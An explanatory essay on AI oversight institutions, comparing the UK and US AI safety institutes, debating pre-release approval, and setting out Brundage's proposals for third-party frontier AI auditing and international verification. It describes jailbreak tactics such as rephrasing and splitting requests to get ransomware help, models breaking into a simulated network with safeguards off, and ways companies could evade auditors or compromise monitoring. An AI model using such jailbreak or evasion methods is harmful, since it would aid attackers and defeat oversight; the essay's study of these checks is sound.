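The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more than three times as many staff as its American counterpart, CAISI, according to Transformer. ABC News reported that CAISI's $10 million was about an eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer put the British budget at almost six times CAISI's. Transformer's ratio is lower mostly because it includes a $10 million loan to CAISI, spread over two years.

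The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it seems to have more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's documentation for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found.

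That last comparison is suggestive, but companies choose what to put in these documents, and CAISI may have reported flaws privately. It also doesn't separate the effect of expertise from the effects of money and political backing, because the UK AISI has more of both. Transformer described CAISI's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, so lack of skill is probably not the main explanation.

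A recent test shows what the British institute can do with its resources. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. No model had beaten the institute's much smaller and weakly defended test network until April.

The conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore measures what the models can do, not how often an attack on a real company would succeed. A minister could still use the result as evidence without relying on OpenAI's own account of its models.

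### Evaluation and approval

Evaluation lets the developer decide whether to release a model, while pre-release approval gives that decision to the government. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as minimum experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new medicines this way. Both systems might use identical tests, but an approving agency must also set and defend a pass mark. The American and British institutes avoided that judgement in their 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

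In May 2026 more than 60 allies of President Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, sent him a letter calling for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). The conservative group Humans First organised the letter. Brundage opposed the call, writing that government approval will "rarely if ever be the right approach for AI".

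The letter's signatories argued that companies racing to build powerful systems cannot police themselves. They compared frontier AI to nuclear materials and aircraft, which governments control or certify before anyone may use them, and warned that models could soon help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. Unlike advice, a veto works even on a developer that would ignore advice. This matters most when the harm would be irreversible, because fines and lawsuits come too late.

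Brundage's remark is brief, and other people have made the fullest objections. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner pointed out that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. In comments quoted by the advocacy group Encode, she argued that barriers to release would do nothing about this and would extend how long only the company has access to its best model. The same page also raises the constitutional objection that requiring permission might be an unlawful prior restraint if models count partly as speech.

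The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argued that pre-approval would weaken the American industry while doing little to limit worldwide access to advanced models. The think tank wanted Congress to give CAISI more money to evaluate advanced models instead. Platformer took the risk of political abuse seriously. An administration could refuse a licence to a model whose answers it considered "woke", or threaten refusal to extract favours from a company.

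The events of June make that last objection hard to dismiss, but they also weaken the case for relying on evaluation alone. The administration stopped a model without a licensing law, through a process that had no published standard and apparently gave its own testers little role. A statutory approval system could at least set out criteria and a right of appeal. Toner's point is harder to answer, because any rule triggered by release, even one that only requires testing, does not cover what happens inside the company beforehand.

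Brundage's opposition to approval is consistent with his calling for a well-funded institute, because good testers are useful with or without a veto. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper he co-wrote, considered licensing as one option without committing each author to it.

OpenAI, his former employer, proposed something in between on the same day as Trump's order. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called on Congress to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to deploy, then publish the findings and its response.

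This would fix two weaknesses of the present arrangement by requiring developers to take part and making it harder for the administration to keep the results from the public, as it has since June. A company that released a model against CAISI's advice would have to explain itself in public. The proposal would also serve OpenAI's interests by replacing state laws on the same risks with a single federal framework and leaving the company in control of its releases.

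OpenAI wants the law to set a time limit for each evaluation and to let the developer release the model without penalty if CAISI misses the limit for lack of staff or hardware. An understaffed centre would then miss deadlines or rush its tests, and the evaluation requirement would have little effect. OpenAI proposes to build up CAISI first, with a statute, better pay, classified computing facilities and a director who reports to a cabinet member, and to make evaluation compulsory only once the centre is ready. But the proposal gives no date or test of readiness, so a Congress that kept the budget at $10 million could postpone the requirement indefinitely.

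## How Brundage divides the work between governments and private auditors

Brundage opposes pre-release approval, so he needs another way to hold AI companies to account. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, a June 2025 Substack post, he argued that governing frontier AI requires standards for safety and security, incentives for the leading developers to follow them, and evidence that they are doing so.

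Brundage used "standards" to mean a detailed, agreed account of what counts as safe and secure enough. He wanted an "expertise-heavy" process to keep it current, and thought a private body such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, might run it. His preferred incentive was a federal law that would fine companies for breaking specified standards while encouraging them to report mistakes honestly. He also wanted insurers, investors and customers to apply pressure, since a company that ignores one kind may respond to another. Evidence could come from what companies publish, outside assessors, and employees with legal protection for reporting dangers.

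He did not say which of these parts needs experts inside government. In the version he prefers, the government probably needs them most for incentives. Only a government can impose a fine, and the officials who impose it must be able to tell a breach of the standard from a reasonable technical judgement that turned out badly. Writing standards and gathering evidence take more technical work, but people outside government can do most of it. Officials would still need to recognise a weak standard or a report with too little evidence, but that is less work than testing every frontier model themselves.

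### What an audit covers

Brundage has favoured outside audits since at least April 2020, when he and many co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a paper on how developers can make claims that others can check. In *The Launch of AVERI*, his January 2026 post introducing the nonprofit, he recalled that his earlier work had linked third-party auditing to the AI arms race. Audits could ease the mutual suspicion that tempts companies to cut corners.

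The fullest account of the idea appeared that same month in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It proposes that auditors use access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Without the evaluation against standards, a company could pass by claiming very little, for example that it "thought about safety" before releasing a system. Any of the paper's 48 authors except Brundage, the corresponding author, may disagree with parts of it, so it is a good guide to his own position.

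The paper treats the whole company as the main thing to audit. An auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The flagship product may be well controlled while staff use a riskier model internally. The company may relax a filter the week after the audit. Or it may protect its public service well but its research servers badly, so that a thief can copy the model and run it without safeguards. Auditors therefore also have to examine the company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions. In a May 2025 post, Brundage had similarly called for more attention to companies' overall practices. An audit of the whole company would cover the internal use that worried Helen Toner.

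### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can conclude | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | They found no glaring problem with a particular system, relying heavily on the company's statements | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
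| AAL-2 | Months, at least | The company's tests and procedures held up where they sampled them | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | The company has no large undisclosed training runs, and most corner-cutting would have come to light | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
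| AAL-4 | Continuous | The company is complying, even if it is assumed to be trying to cheat | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The largest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but they assume the company is not actively deceiving its auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible during 2027 with enough early investment.

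They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. If the figures are roughly right, AAL-2 audits of the five American developers with CAISI testing agreements would cost at least $5 million in total, about half of what Congress allows the centre each year.

### An illustration: one claim, three checks

Suppose a developer announces that its new model's safeguards stop people from getting help writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. This example is invented, but its methods come from the paper and the institutes' past tests.

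A government institute tests the model for a few weeks before release. Its staff rephrase the request, split it into innocent-looking steps and try known jailbreaks. If any of these works, they have refuted the claim for that version, and the developer can fix the flaw. If nothing works, they know only that they couldn't get past the safeguards in the time they had. They don't know whether the company will keep the same filters at release, or whether it will give some business customers weaker ones.

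In an AAL-1 audit, the company supplies several versions of the model and lets the auditors switch the filters off, so they can test how much safety depends on them. A gap in the filters matters less if the model writes useless ransomware without them. The auditors also read some internal documents and ask key staff who is responsible for the safeguards. They can report that they found no way past the filters and no glaring mismatch between the company's policy and its paperwork, but they still have to trust that staff do what the paperwork describes. A government institute with good access could do much of this too, so there is no sharp line between its test and an AAL-1 audit.

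AAL-2 auditors have months, and they check some of these points directly. They repeat a sample of the company's ransomware tests, which could reveal that it published only its best results. They compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model on sale is the one they examined. They also read the records of the release decision, study past incidents and interview staff in several departments about what happens in practice. They can then say that the company followed its release procedure and that the safeguards worked as described in the systems they sampled, but they cannot rule out an unfiltered copy running on servers they weren't told about.

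### Why private auditors

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that governments could do some of this auditing, citing the British and American institutes' work as an example. But they object to relying on governments for most or all of it, and want to avoid depending entirely on the state's "technical expertise, capacity, and agility". Frontier systems change quickly, and auditors need rare skills and extended access to confidential material. Most governments struggle to hire and keep people with those skills, while private organisations can pay more and grow faster.

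They also have a political reason for preferring private auditors. Governments will regulate AI, enforce the rules and use the technology for national security, so making them the main auditors too would concentrate a great deal of power. Private auditing also makes politically motivated investigations less likely. This argument looks stronger since the US administration's action against Fable in June 2026.

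The argument about staffing is weaker, at least for now. By the paper's own estimates, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AISI had more technical staff than the two combined. CAISI was much smaller, but the British example suggests that a government can build such a team if it is willing to pay for one.

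Private evaluators have since gained better access. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR staff examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on the risks of AI agents inside those companies. Few if any outsiders had this much access when Brundage's paper came out.

Some of the paper's authors have a stake in its proposal. They include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which could win work as auditors, and of the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that helps fund AVERI. Brundage says that no single donor provides most of AVERI's money and that, apart from pilot projects, AVERI does not aim to do audits itself. These interests are a reason to want evidence from people who would not benefit, though they do not make the argument wrong.

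### What remains for the state

Brundage and his colleagues want a system that is "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, and punish negligent or misleading audits. They would protect good-faith auditors from lawsuits, and help fund research into the methods that AAL-3 and AAL-4 require. They would also require audits before buying AI, especially for health and defence.

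Procurement rules would not cover developers that don't sell to governments. Brundage and his coauthors discuss covering these developers through a general legal requirement but do not commit to a particular design. They worry that a mandate could burden companies without making anyone safer, partly because existing laws contain few substantive standards for auditors to apply.

They model the overseer of the auditors on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed and investors learned how badly its accounts had misled them. The PCAOB sets standards for financial audits, inspects audit firms and disciplines them. An equivalent for AI would accredit auditors and check their work, perhaps by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing the results. It could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation.

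The government would have final approval of the overseer's standards, but the overseer would not be a government department. It could therefore offer what Brundage called "better-than-government salaries" and avoid the pay limits that constrain CAISI. To prevent capture, the paper proposes that many board members come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and that several governments be able to appoint and remove them.

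### Verification between states

AAL-4 is partly meant for agreements between rival governments. The United States and China, for example, might agree on basic safety rules for their most powerful systems, but each would suspect the other of cheating. Brundage and colleagues think competing governments are unlikely to let each other look deeply into their AI companies, but that independent auditors could act as trusted intermediaries. Several separate audit teams would use tamper-evident logs, chips that cryptographically prove their configuration, and short-notice inspections. Governments would probably still have to provide enforcement, legitimacy and access to national security information.

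In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written in June 2025 during the bombing of Iran, Brundage discussed proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such a body would need access to the largest data centres and their supply chains, and enough expertise and neutrality for nearly everyone to believe its findings. He liked the idea and thought computing power would be easier to monitor than nuclear material. One company, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and another, ASML, supplies the machines that print them, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons.

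But Brundage did not think inspectors would be enough. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, and the war happened anyway. Inspectors can establish that a country has broken the rules, but that doesn't settle what others should do about it.

Some facts are also hard to inspect, which Brundage called the "last mile" problem. Large-scale uranium enrichment is fairly visible, but a decision to build a weapon is not, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build one. Likewise, inspectors might keep track of the world's ten largest data centres but struggle with the top hundred, or fail to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, but Brundage thought some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or even seconds,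 though he was unsure. He suggested that AI systems might eventually help with the auditing.

The Iranian case suggests that governments need their own AI experts, though Brundage did not draw that conclusion. Governments that receive the same inspection reports still rely on their own analysts for whatever the inspectors cannot see. A state without AI experts would have to guess or accept another country's interpretation.

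### Who pays, and who judges the auditors

An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to go easy on the client. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An unpaid AI evaluator can face similar pressure, because a company that dislikes a report may refuse access to its next model.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to avoid depending on any one client, keep auditing separate from consulting, and wait before moving to or from a company they audit. They also say that payment must never depend on the findings and that lead auditors should own no shares in the company. They consider having insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry levy pay for audits. They recommend none of these options because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they call for progress by the end of 2026.

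The paper cites one relevant experiment, by Esther Duflo and colleagues, on pollution auditors in India. The auditors reported more truthfully after the researchers assigned them to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their work. This is encouraging, although measuring smoke from a chimney is much easier than judging an AI company. The paper would still let companies pay their own auditors at the two levels it recommends for immediate use, and would require someone else to pay from AAL-3 upwards.

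METR's record provides some reassurance that private auditors won't go easy on the companies they audit. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Among other things, METR criticised the size and framing of a survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. Anthropic still gave METR extensive access again later that year. But METR took no payment for that work, so we can infer little from its independence about how a commercial auditor would behave.

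A government also has to be able to judge the auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that overseers who do not understand an industry can become "rubber stamps", and cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of excessive deference to a manufacturer. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify much of the aircraft itself, and two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators' difficulty in matching private salaries is one of the paper's reasons for preferring private auditors, but it would also affect the officials who supervise those auditors.

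A well-paid overseer outside government would solve much of this, because a few dozen good people could probably inspect the work of many auditors. Someone in government would still have to decide whether to approve the overseer's standards, and notice if it had grown too close to the industry. Private auditing therefore reduces the number of experts a state needs, but the state still needs some.

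### What outsiders could check at Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

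The access mattered because readers of the public version could not have known how close Anthropic's estimate was to a factor of two. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a higher figure described as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

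They still cannot check METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent omission, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

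Brundage and colleagues expect some redaction, so they propose that the company's board, and in some cases its regulators, receive the full report, while the auditor confirms that the public summary is fair. A regulator could then give the full report a second review, which the public could not do, as long as it employed people able to understand the evidence. Confidentiality is one of the better arguments for keeping experts in government, even if private auditors do most of the auditing.

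Illinois will be an early test of this division. In July 2026 it became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Brundage wanted a federal law rather than a patchwork of state ones. The Illinois law also risks a problem that he and his co-authors foresaw, in which demand for audits outruns the supply of good auditors and encourages rushed, poor work. They estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on evaluating frontier AI safety, including those in government institutes. Unless someone sets up an overseer before 2028, Illinois will have to find its own way to tell thorough audits from superficial ones.
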